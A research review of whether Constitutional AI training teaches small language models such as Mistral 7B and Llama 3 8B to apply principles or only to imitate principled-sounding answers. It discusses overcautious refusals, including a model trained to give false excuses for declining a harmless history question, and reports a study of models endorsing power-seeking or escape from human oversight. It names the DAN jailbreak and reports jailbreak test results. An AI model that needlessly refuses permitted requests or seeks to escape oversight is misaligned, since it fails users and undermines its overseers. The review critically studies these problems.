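# Does Principle-Based Self-Critique Training Teach Small Language Models to Reason or to Imitate?

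## How the training works and what the question means

Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in December 2022, trains a language model to follow written rules by having a model criticize and rewrite its own answers. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, a phase called pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. Before Constitutional AI, developers usually taught models what to decline by collecting tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers was better. Anthropic replaced the human judgments about harm with a short list of rules, called the *constitution*. Each rule is a *principle*, such as "avoid helping with crime".

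Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers outside the company have since tried the method on open models with 7 or 8 billion. Their models fulfil fewer harmful requests afterwards, but it is much less clear what they have learned. They may have learned to apply the principles, including in situations that training never covered, or they may have learned how a principled answer usually sounds. In this report, small models are those with up to about 10 billion parameters.

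### From one request to a trained model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm, answers by recommending a fictitious app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes a *self-critique* saying that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Next, it receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The resulting *revision* calls the hacking an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions legal trouble.

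At this stage, a principle is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique and one asking for a rewrite. Anthropic wrote 16 pairs, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each round. Each request went through four rounds, and each new critique addressed the latest revision. The model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. They started with about 183,000 requests, most of them model-generated, that were meant to provoke harmful answers, and ended with about 730,000 revisions.

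The next step is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Anthropic started with a pretrained model, rather than the helpful one that had written the drafts, and trained it to produce the revisions in reply to the original requests. The researchers mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to the same request. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and a randomly drawn principle, such as one asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers record the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and to "B", so the data includes how close each judgment was. Judgments made by a model instead of a person are called *AI feedback*. The researchers train a preference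 model on this feedback and on human judgments about helpfulness, so that it can score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score higher.

### The shortcut in the open replications

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a separate scoring model and a training loop that keeps generating new answers, and it is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Their starting point is the usual objective: make the expected reward $r$ as high as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. For any one request, the best model for that objective gives an answer $y$ the probability

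$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \,/\, Z,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the answer's probability under the reference model and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that request add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z]$. Rafailov and colleagues then use a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training pushes down, and it contains nothing but the probabilities of two language models:

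$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a request and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training pushes down the average of the loss over all such pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ once it has the request.
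- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning.
- $d(y)$ measures how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the reference. It is negative for an answer that has become less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

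At the start the two models are identical, so $d$ is zero for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer about 150 times more likely than under the reference model and the rejected answer about 150 times less likely, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 1 and the loss is about 0.31. The pair also changes the parameters less than before, because the update gives most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without that weighting.

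The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. Every difference between the preferred and rejected answers therefore affects the training, whether it is the decision to decline, the reason given or a friendly closing line. Nothing in the formula indicates which differences made the preferred answer better.

The open replications use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but they build their preference pairs differently. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, worked with Llama 3 8B and stayed close to Anthropic's method. The fine-tuned model answers twice, and OpenAI's GPT-4o uses a principle to pick the better answer. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), which used Mistral 7B, takes the revision as the preferred answer and the first draft as the rejected one. No model compares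 the two, so the principle affects the pair only through the revision. A draft and its revision are likely to differ in tone throughout, which gives DPO many differences in style to learn from.

### What the model learns to reproduce

The wifi exchange produces one training example, which consists of the user's request and the revised answer. The harmful draft, the principle and the critique are left out. Both open replications follow Anthropic in fine-tuning only on the request and the revised answer. The finished model therefore answers in one step and is never trained to do the checking that produced its training data. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out the same gap in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* when they distinguish their method from Constitutional AI.

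The model therefore has to infer any reasoning from finished answers, and more than one rule fits them. Training on the wifi example could strengthen a rule about other people's privacy. It could also strengthen a link between the word "hack" and a paragraph that opens with a warning and ends with the law. Either would lower the loss. The revision does include some reasoning, since it says why the hacking is wrong, and Anthropic wanted answers that explain an objection. But a model can learn to repeat a sentence about privacy as readily as an apology, and the text does not show whether the reason affected the answer.

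Bell and colleagues train their models to write a draft, then a critique of the draft against the principles, then a final answer, all in one output. The prompt contains a constitution drawn afresh from a pool of 125 training principles, so there is no fixed list to memorize. In the reinforcement learning phase that follows, a judge model compares the final answer with the draft, and the training rewards real improvement. Other methods train on text that explains why a rule holds. *Reflect* (2026) uses no training and instead prompts an existing model to critique and revise its draft when it answers.

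When the critique is visible, a researcher can check whether the final answer repairs the fault that the critique names. This check is useful but limited, because critiques also have a typical form that a model can copy. In the phase that teaches the format, Bell and colleagues' models learn from critiques and revisions that the larger model GPT-4.1 wrote.

### The 2023 claims about style

The best-known version of the suspicion that fine-tuning changes little beyond the surface dates from May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a large model, with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 selected examples. People rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The team proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and later training teaches it which formats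 to use with users. In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Raters found about 70% of the outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of factual questions fell from 17 to 10, while the share of its answers that the team measured as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. Later work qualified the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that improvements in format level off after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving with thousands more, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*,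 made it measurable by using the length of the shortest program that brings a given model to a given score. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Pretraining made such performance reachable, though sometimes only with a program gigabytes long, and post-training shortened the program by several orders of magnitude.

A program of a few kilobytes might activate a general habit that pretraining had prepared, or it might activate a tone of voice. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their results do not show which of these training on principles would activate.

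Another result from Raghavendra and colleagues bears more directly on small models because it concerns how researchers score them. They trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The *LIMA* version solved 14.7% of school-level test problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it chose the *LIMA* version's in 84.4% of comparisons. A judge that prefers polished wrong answers to correct ones might also score a model on how polished its moral language is rather than on how well it behaves.

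### Imitation, internalization and two things that resemble them

*Imitation* here means that a model reproduces the wording or typical form of principled answers, but its behaviour in new cases does not follow the principle. *Internalization* means that its behaviour follows the principle even where wording and familiar examples give no guidance or point the other way. Both terms describe behaviour, so a model could internalize a principle without understanding it in any richer sense. A model that imitates should perform differently from one that internalizes on three kinds of test.

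A *held-out case* is a new situation under a principle used in training. For example, if the principle is against invading people's privacy and the training requests were about wifi networks and passwords, a held-out case could be a user asking how to read a partner's messages while the partner is asleep. If the model has internalized the principle, its answer should depend on whether the partner consents. If it imitates, its answers should get worse as requests look less like the ones in training. *LIMA* reports a small example of such a decline, again in a model with 65 billion parameters. With just 13 safety examples in training, the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail where the intent was implicit. This is weak evidence because there were only ten such prompts. Success on held-out cases is also weak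 evidence for internalization, since a new request may resemble the old ones in ways nobody noticed.

A *held-out principle* is one that training did not use or did not demonstrate. A model that has internalized a rule about privacy has no particular reason to follow an unrelated rule about, say, writing for children. But if training has taught it to apply principles in general, it should follow the new rule once the prompt states it. An imitating model would more likely repeat the warnings and considerate tone it learned in training, whether or not they suit a text for children.

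The two types of model differ most in a *conflict case*, where the principle and a simpler cue call for different answers. For example, someone who has forgotten the password to their own router might ask how to hack into it. The principle permits helping, but the word "hack" suggests refusing. Someone else might ask, very politely, how to get a laptop back onto the neighbour's network "without bothering her for the password". The principle calls for refusing, but the request contains no alarming word. A model that follows the cue wrongly refuses the first request and wrongly helps with the second. Real models will probably fall between the two types, and may well have internalized one principle while only echoing another.

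*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, can produce the same improvement without self-critique. Gudibande and colleagues found that their small models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Several experiments on principles also use a stronger model. In Zhang's, GPT-4o chose between the answers, and the instruction data used before any critique came from GPT-4. A gain in such an experiment may come from the stronger model's outputs or choices rather than from self-critique. A gain from distillation also doesn't show whether the student model has internalized anything, since it can copy the teacher's judgment or only its phrases.

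A model may also just refuse more requests. Researchers often report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, but it would also refuse to help the owner of the router. Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in their own models. With too much reinforcement learning, answers became overly harsh or included stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Researchers therefore also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful before they can treat a lower attack success rate as good evidence that the model applies its principles.

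### What people expect the training to do

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the hopeful account in Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023). He argues that a model can improve its behaviour without teaching itself more ethics than it started with. GPT-4 could write a good essay on why racism is bad and still give racist answers, because its knowledge of ethics had little influence on its answers. Constitutional AI connects the "intellectual-knowledge-of-ethics module" to the "motivation module". He compares this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients use their considered judgment to correct their automatic thoughts. But he cautions that training yields answers that work within some range of situations, and that outside that range the method has the same trouble as every other.

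Alexander's argument assumes that the model knows more than it acts on. This is easy to accept for a large model but an open question for a small one, since Bai and colleagues found that models identify harm better as they become more capable. Hugging Face reports that Mistral 7B sometimes failed to recognize that its answer broke a principle, and that small models in particular need worked examples or need their output cleaned up. When the critique misses the fault, the training has no knowledge to connect to the model's behavior.

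Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that below a threshold of roughly 50 billion parameters, revision often makes an answer less coherent even when it satisfies the constitution, and the model learns to "parrot safety language without semantic understanding". They add that refusing every ambiguous request is an easier way to reduce risk than weighing the principles, so training tends to make models too cautious. They cite no experiment for the threshold. They also conflate two claims. Incoherent revisions would give a model poor text to learn from, but better data would not settle whether a model that learns from good revisions picks up the rule or the phrasing. Bai and colleagues found that written critiques improved the revisions of smaller models more than those of larger ones, which is hard to reconcile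 with a threshold below which the process stops working.

Zhang draws a related conclusion from an experiment, that self-improvement, like reasoning and mathematical ability, is an "emergent property" that appears only in larger models. The evidence is a single run on Llama 3 8B, after which the model gave fewer harmful answers but also began repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traces the repetition to strings of emojis in the revisions used for fine-tuning, which sounds at least partly like a data-cleaning problem. Zhang also did not train a larger model the same way for comparison. *Reflect*, by contrast, reports that critique and revision are effective across different model sizes. That result comes from prompting alone, so it concerns whether a model can apply a principle when asked and leaves open whether training on the revisions makes it do so unasked.

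## Mistral 7B: refusals and a copied tone

In February 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published a full recipe for Constitutional AI with Mistral 7B, including the data and the trained models. It was the first widely used open version. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) ran the recipe with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. NVIDIA also wrote a tutorial that takes Mistral 7B through Anthropic's original stages.

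The recipe is dated because open models have improved a great deal since. The Mistral model that wrote the training data also had few safeguards, which made gains easy to see. The recipe still matters because Hugging Face ran it twice, once with ordinary revisions and once with sarcastic ones. Comparing the two runs helps separate the tone of a refusal from the refusal itself.

### The training data

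Hugging Face took about 42,600 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, answered each prompt, criticized its answer under a principle from Anthropic's list and rewrote it. The team then trained the base Mistral 7B, which had only been pretrained, using half of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning and the other half for DPO preference pairs. To keep the model helpful, they added ordinary conversations to the first stage and general preference data to the second. No larger model criticized or rewrote the answers to the harmful prompts, so a larger critic cannot explain the gains in safety.

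When the prompt contained only the principles, some revisions opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which the new model would have learned to repeat. The team therefore added worked examples to the prompt, and wrote its own because Anthropic's came from very different models. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* (Bevan, 2024) borrowed the team's examples for a 12-billion-parameter model, slightly above the small range, but they helped only partly. Some revisions still opened with such phrases, and filtering rules did not catch them all.

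The worked examples also gave Mistral a way to refuse. In one, a user asks for ideas for pranking a boss, and the draft lists ten, from a humorous email signature to a request for money sent in the boss's name. The instruction is to remove harmful content, which would allow the signature to stay, but the example revision contains no pranks. It acknowledges the request, continues with "but it's important to consider the potential harm" and lists the harms. Mistral wrote its revisions with examples like this in its prompt, so the same pattern probably appears in much of the data, whichever principle applied.

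Some principles had nothing to do with the request. *Contextual Constitutional AI* (2024), a course project by LessWrong forum user aksh-n, gives an example from a later version of Mistral 7B Instruct. The model's first answer explains how to steal an iPhone. Its critique, based on a principle about misogyny, discusses whether the word "distraction" objectifies women, a reading it describes as "far-fetched". The revised answer still includes the plan for the theft.

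### Ten test prompts

Hugging Face tested safety on ten prompts from the held-out part of the dataset, including questions about stealing a neighbour's pet, making someone ill with poison and monitoring a spouse. The team also tried the prompts with an instruction to avoid insensitive or illegal answers, with a jailbreak, and with both. The jailbreak, known as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells the model to play a character who never says it can't do something. The table gives the number of prompts, out of ten, on which each model avoided undesirable content.

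| Model | Prompt alone | With safety instruction | With jailbreak | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (fine-tuning and DPO) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Constitutional, fine-tuning only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Constitutional, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Sarcastic, fine-tuning only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Sarcastic, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Ten prompts are barely enough to suggest that the training reduced harmful answers. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally safe. This is about 0.03 for 10 against 5, and about 0.14 for 5 against 1 under the jailbreak. Even the 0.03 slightly overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the models received separate sets of prompts, when both received the same ten. A paired test uses only the five prompts on which the models differed. All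 five favoured the constitutional model, but if the models were equally safe, all five would favour the same model about 6% of the time. The perfect score also doesn't rule out frequent failures, since a model that gave harmful answers to a quarter of such prompts would still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen tries.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Hugging Face called this part of its work a "vibes based evaluation". When aksh-n reused the ten prompts, the one about how people hack into wifi was hard to label because a general overview of hacking could count either way. When Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, did the scoring, it passed some answers that opened with a caution and then gave the harmful information, so its scores can credit a model for merely imitating a cautious tone.

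The baseline's response to the safety instruction is a small example of the same thing. With the rule stated in the prompt, it avoided harm on four prompts instead of five. Hugging Face found that when the baseline was asked how to tarnish somebody's reputation, the instruction only added a few safety keywords to an answer that was still undesirable. The constitutional models didn't have this problem on the ten plain prompts, so training on revisions changed whether the model helped, not just the words it used. But these prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so they are the easiest kind of held-out test.

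### Helpfulness

Hugging Face measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. A model scores the answers from 1 to 10. Although the constitutional data contained many refusals, the score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38 when the team added 15% of it to fine-tuning, and kept rising as they added more. After DPO the scores varied more, with no clear drop.

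The team attributes the gain to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly strong model that wrote the revisions and so passed some of its helpfulness to the new models. That would make the gain a product of distillation. The results in *Contextual Constitutional AI* fit this account. Training there started from the Instruct model itself, so its own revisions could add little helpfulness, and all six trained versions scored below it, at 5.35 to 6.15 against 6.62. The size of Hugging Face's gain is also in some doubt, because a user reported in its code repository in March 2024 that the constitutional models did not reach the published scores.

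If helpfulness can pass from one model to another through revisions, so can a manner of speaking. Hugging Face's second experiment showed how easily.

### The sarcastic model

To show that the method was flexible, the team tried to copy the style of Grok, xAI's assistant. They kept the same criteria for critiques but changed two of the rewriting instructions. The model now had to "sarcastically call out" insensitivity, sexism or racism in one kind of revision, and refuse "with a bit of humor" to help with crime in the other. The team used new worked examples to demonstrate the tone, including one that begins "Oh honey, are you under a lot of stress?"

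The resulting models were sarcastic, and they avoided harm about as often as the ordinary ones. Under the jailbreak, the sarcastic model with DPO avoided harm on 9 of the ten prompts, compared with 5 for the ordinary one, but that difference also has a p-value of about 0.14. If the difference is real, it may be because the jailbreak forbids the model to say that it can't do something, and the sarcastic model can refuse without saying so by making a joke at the user's expense.

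DPO strengthened the tone too much. The model picked up both the sarcastic style and the ordinary one, probably because the general preference data contained ordinary responses. In further testing, the team found the DPO model "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the version with fine-tuning only. This is unsurprising given how they built the pairs. The reason a draft was harmful varied from request to request, but every pair set a sarcastic revision against a plain draft, so DPO rewarded sarcasm each time.

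The training log for Hugging Face's ordinary constitutional model, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, also has signs of over-training. The loss on the training pairs fell from 0.68 to about 0.02 over three passes through the data. On pairs kept out of training, it reached its lowest point of 0.50 early in the second pass and then rose to 0.63. The model ranked about two thirds of those pairs correctly at both points, so the extra training mostly made it more confident, including where it was wrong. Both answers in these pairs also became much less likely than under the reference model, with $d$ in the DPO formula ending at about −99 for the preferred answers and −145 for the rejected ones. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall while the model moves away from both and towards text that nobody chose. The log covers both general preference pairs and constitutional ones,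 so it can't show which of them the model memorized.

Hugging Face quotes a few rows from the sarcastic dataset, and in two of them the revision adopts the tone without following the principle. One user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. The revision mocks the idea, then advises that "it's better to do it at night when there's less people around", and then recommends a legal way to make money. Another prompt is "Hispanic Word of the Day", a harmless request for vocabulary. The revision reads, "I bet you don't even know what it means to be Hispanic", although the process was meant to call out insensitivity. In a third row, the revision refuses a prompt about embezzlement but closes by suggesting that the user leave illegal activities "to the professionals".

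These rows are training data from the Instruct model, and Hugging Face picked them because they were funny, so they don't show how often such failures occur. They do show that a 7B model could follow an instruction about tone while missing the purpose of the principle attached to it. Such rows train a model consistently in sarcasm but only unevenly in avoiding harm.

### What the refusals leave open

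The principle may have transferred as well. Both versions of Mistral may have learned that theft and poisoning hurt people, and expressed this in different tones. Or they may have learned only to refuse questions about theft and poison, and copied the tone of their revisions. Nearly all the constitutional prompts were meant to provoke harmful answers, so either lesson would have produced the scores in the table.

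Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, make the related point that refusals reveal little, since many ethical views lead to the same answer when a user wants to steal his grandfather's wallet. They trained the same base Mistral 7B on revisions written under three constitutions: a general list of helpful and harmless principles, one that drew on Aristotle's ethics of virtue, and one requiring the model to be subordinate to humans. They then tested whether the models would endorse 779 statements on topics outside that training, such as gaining power or escaping human oversight. The general model gave the riskier answer 44% of the time, the virtuous one 49% and the subordinate one 22%. With a different method of judging, the figures were 55%, 57% and 39%.

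So a 7B model can learn something from a particular constitution that a test of refusals would miss, at least when the constitutions differ as sharply as the subordinate one did from the others. It is less clear what the model learns. A model that has learned to refuse in a deferential voice might well endorse deferential statements without acting on them. A model with 405 billion parameters wrote the critiques and revisions, so the result doesn't show that Mistral could have produced such data itself.

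The project by aksh-n offers a hint in the other direction. It compared two models trained on the same number of prompts. One was trained with randomly drawn principles. For the other, a relevant principle replaced the random one wherever the Instruct model had found a fault in its draft. After DPO, both models avoided harm on all ten prompts, with and without the jailbreak. If the models were learning how a principle bears on a case, relevant principles should help, but the test could not show such a benefit because both models got the maximum score.

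Hugging Face could have checked whether the principles mattered by training another copy of Mistral 7B on the same prompts with plain refusals, written without any principle or critique. If that copy had also scored ten out of ten, the principles would have added nothing that this test could detect. The team could also have left one principle out of training, such as the one about crime, then stated it in the prompt to see whether the model applied it. The safety instruction in the table comes closest to this, but it names faults that the training had already covered.

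The most obvious gap in the evaluation is harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. MT-Bench would hardly detect needless refusals of such requests, since its questions are ordinary. The reply to "Hispanic Word of the Day" suggests that the sarcastic model, at least, might have done badly on them.

Refusing also fails to satisfy some principles. In *Exploring the use of Constitutional AI to reduce sycophancy in LLMs*, Eliseev tried the method on a compressed Mistral 7B with a constitution against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Eliseev found a constitution that reduced sycophancy by about 26.5%, but the models fine-tuned with the method became more sycophantic. This was a four-week course project, so the evidence is weak.

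## Llama 3 8B: fewer harmful answers and a collapse into stock phrases

In April 2025, Zhang, at Stanford University, described a Llama 3 8B model that fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than before training but had also copied friendly farewells, which it repeated over and over. Nobody had wanted these farewells, whereas Hugging Face's team had asked for the tone that its Mistral models copied. Later writers have taken the Llama result as a warning about small models in general.

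### How Zhang built the data

Zhang first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, so that the model could hold a conversation. Zhang then used critique and revision on provocative questions from Anthropic's public collection to produce about 11,000 conversations, and used 10,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers to the same questions. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs without a clear preference, which left about 5,000 pairs for DPO and 1,000 for testing.

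Llama wrote the critiques and revisions itself, but a much stronger model supplied the preferences. Zhang's run used 10,000 revisions, compared with about 730,000 in Anthropic's. Unlike Anthropic and Hugging Face, Zhang doesn't describe mixing in ordinary helpful conversations.

In one example, a user asks which bank robbers were the most effective and got away with it. Llama drafts a list that starts with John Dillinger. In its critique, it finds nothing offensive in the list but objects that the question hints at admiration for criminals. It then replaces the history with a statement about how serious crime is. After fine-tuning, the model gives two new answers. In the first, it apologizes that it can't provide any information because this would take "an immense amount of research". In the second, it explains that bank robbery is a serious crime and that a robber's success is no reason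 to celebrate it. GPT-4o compares the two using a principle about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and picks the first.

Neither answer is toxic or biased, so the principle hardly distinguishes them. DPO then makes a false excuse more likely and a moral reason less likely. Anthropic instead told the people who compared its models to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones. The original question, about history, was also fairly harmless. Zhang includes the example only to illustrate the format, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o chose this way. But a model trained on many such pairs would learn to decline without learning the reasons for declining.

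### What improved and what got worse

Zhang compared the final model with the version trained only on Alpaca-GPT4. The safety test was HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests assembled by other researchers.

| Measure | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HeX-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

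The paper's abstract reports a 40.8% reduction in attack success "in MTBench", but the figure comes from HeX-PHI. The reduction is relative, and the absolute drop is 29 percentage points.

HeX-PHI is a better test than Hugging Face's ten prompts because its requests come from a different collection than the training questions, so the model had learned something that carried over to new requests. However, Zhang didn't test the model between the two stages, so the gain could come from Llama's own revisions, GPT-4o's choices or both. Zhang also didn't check how often the model refused harmless requests, and the bank robber example suggests that it may have refused them more often.

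More than four fifths of the loss in helpfulness came in the second turn of MT-Bench, which is a follow-up to the first question. Scores fell by one point there, compared with 0.22 in the first turn. MT-Bench's questions are ordinary, and a habit of refusing should lower first-turn scores as well, which casts doubt on Zhang's suggestion that the model lost points because it declined some toxic questions.

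The repeated farewells might explain the pattern better. A model answering a follow-up has its first answer in its context, and language models tend to continue repetition already in the text, so a first answer that ends in a loop is likely to hurt the second. Alternatively, training on single exchanges may have weakened the model's already poor ability to follow a conversation. The baseline scored 1.57 points lower on second turns than on first ones. Zhang doesn't break the scores down in a way that would separate these explanations.

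### The repeated farewells

In the output that Zhang quotes, the model offers further help, wishes the user a great day, adds a smiley and then starts again with slightly different wording. Zhang attributes this to the model overfitting to the strings of emojis in many of the revisions and extending the repetition to whole sentences.

The loops are direct evidence that the model copied surface features. A refusal to explain a robbery could come from a principle or from a familiar phrase, and the text would look the same either way. But a principle about harm gives no reason to repeat a smiley, so the repetition can only come from the form of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning gives an emoji as much weight as a word in the refusal.

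Zhang's emoji explanation is less certain, because it comes from reading the data and the 2025 paper doesn't include a run without emojis. A model that hasn't learned when to stop could produce similar text, since the most likely continuation of a finished, friendly answer is another friendly line. Zhang also doesn't report how many answers looped.

The model could have learned both to loop and to follow a useful rule from the same 10,000 revisions. The loops came at the end of an answer, after the model had already helped or declined, and the rate at which it fulfilled harmful requests fell by 29 percentage points. HeX-PHI results don't show whether it learned a principle or a readiness to refuse anything that sounds criminal.

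Zhang calls the failure "model collapse", but that term usually refers to a gradual decline in performance when models train repeatedly on self-generated data, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues use it in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*. Llama went through two stages of training and developed a specific defect in how it ended its answers. A defect like that might have a simple remedy, and Zhang proposed having a stronger model clean the revisions before training.

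### The cleaned rerun

About a year later, Zhang tried this remedy in a course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. The 2026 schedule for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists June 8 as the deadline for project reports.

Zhang used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to clean the text. He instructed it to reduce repeated sentences to one, remove piles of sign-offs, emojis and stray foreign characters, and delete endings that broke off mid-sentence, without adding content or changing how far an answer complied with the request. Zhang cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning, and later cleaned both answers in each pair before GPT-4o judged them. Without the second cleaning, DPO could have trained any repetition left in the fine-tuned model's answers back into the model.

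Training was stable. Over a single pass through 9,844 preference pairs, the DPO loss fell from 0.68 to 0.60 and preference accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.68. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, or $d(y_w) > d(y_l)$ in the notation of the DPO formula. Zhang argues that the model learned the judge's preference, since it "started below chance" and ended near 0.68.

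The low starting accuracy probably means very little, because $d$ is zero for both answers before the first update and the usual software counts a tie as a miss. The final value of 0.68 is a rough estimate of how well the model ranks new pairs of the same kind, since the run made only one pass and the software scored each pair before the model trained on it. Hugging Face's Mistral also ranked about two thirds of its held-out pairs correctly. The update was also gentle. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the final averages correspond to preferred answers becoming about 100 times more likely than under the reference model and rejected ones about 2.5 times more likely. In Hugging Face's run, both had become much less likely.

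These numbers don't show whether the loops are gone. They measure the probabilities the model gives to answers already in the dataset, while looping happens when the model writes its own answer and fails to stop. Zhang also notes that the new curves match the healthy portion of those from the 2025 run, which ended in loops.

*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, an undated blog post, describes a very small replication in which high preference accuracy came with almost no change in behaviour. The author started from a pretrained-only 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, fine-tuned it on six human-written answers, then used DPO on 42 pairs of drafts and revisions. Across ten random seeds, preference accuracy reached 80 to 100%, but the attack success rate on 24 jailbreak prompts only fell from 88.75% to 87.92%, or two fewer successes in 240 attempts. The comparison with Zhang's single pass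 is imperfect because the model trained for 500 steps on 42 pairs and could easily have memorized them. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a 3B model could learn from more data.

Zhang prepared tests that would settle the question but had not run them when the report was due. They cover helpfulness on MT-Bench, attack success as classified by GPT-4o, and several measures of repetition, including the share of answers whose last sentence appeared earlier in the same answer. Some of the repetition could have been measured without new model output, because the fine-tuned model had already written more than 20,000 answers for the preference pairs. Counting the loops in those answers before the second cleaning would have shown whether the first cleaning worked.

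Others may have trouble running the tests on the final model because its upload is probably incomplete. Hugging Face lists it at 266,000 parameters, while the version from before DPO has 8 billion. That earlier version could still be used to test for loops after fine-tuning.

Even good results wouldn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because the rerun also had about twice as many preference pairs as the original. GPT-4o-mini removed only obvious defects, so a model trained on the cleaned revisions could still learn a standard warning or expression of concern that no repetition test would detect.

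### Is size the cause?

Zhang's 2025 paper supports the claim that self-improvement emerges only with size by contrasting Llama with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which, Zhang writes, does not have the problem. Other papers state the result more generally. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites it for the claim that synthetic data can make smaller models collapse. *Constitutional AI from Base Models* credits the paper to the wrong authors and cites it as a sign that 3 billion parameters may be near the minimum.

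But Anthropic's large model had a similar problem. When over-trained, it added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts. One prompt asked whether white people are superior to other races. The model answered that the idea is false and deeply harmful, and explained why. It then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offered to listen, though nothing in the question suggested that the user needed comfort.

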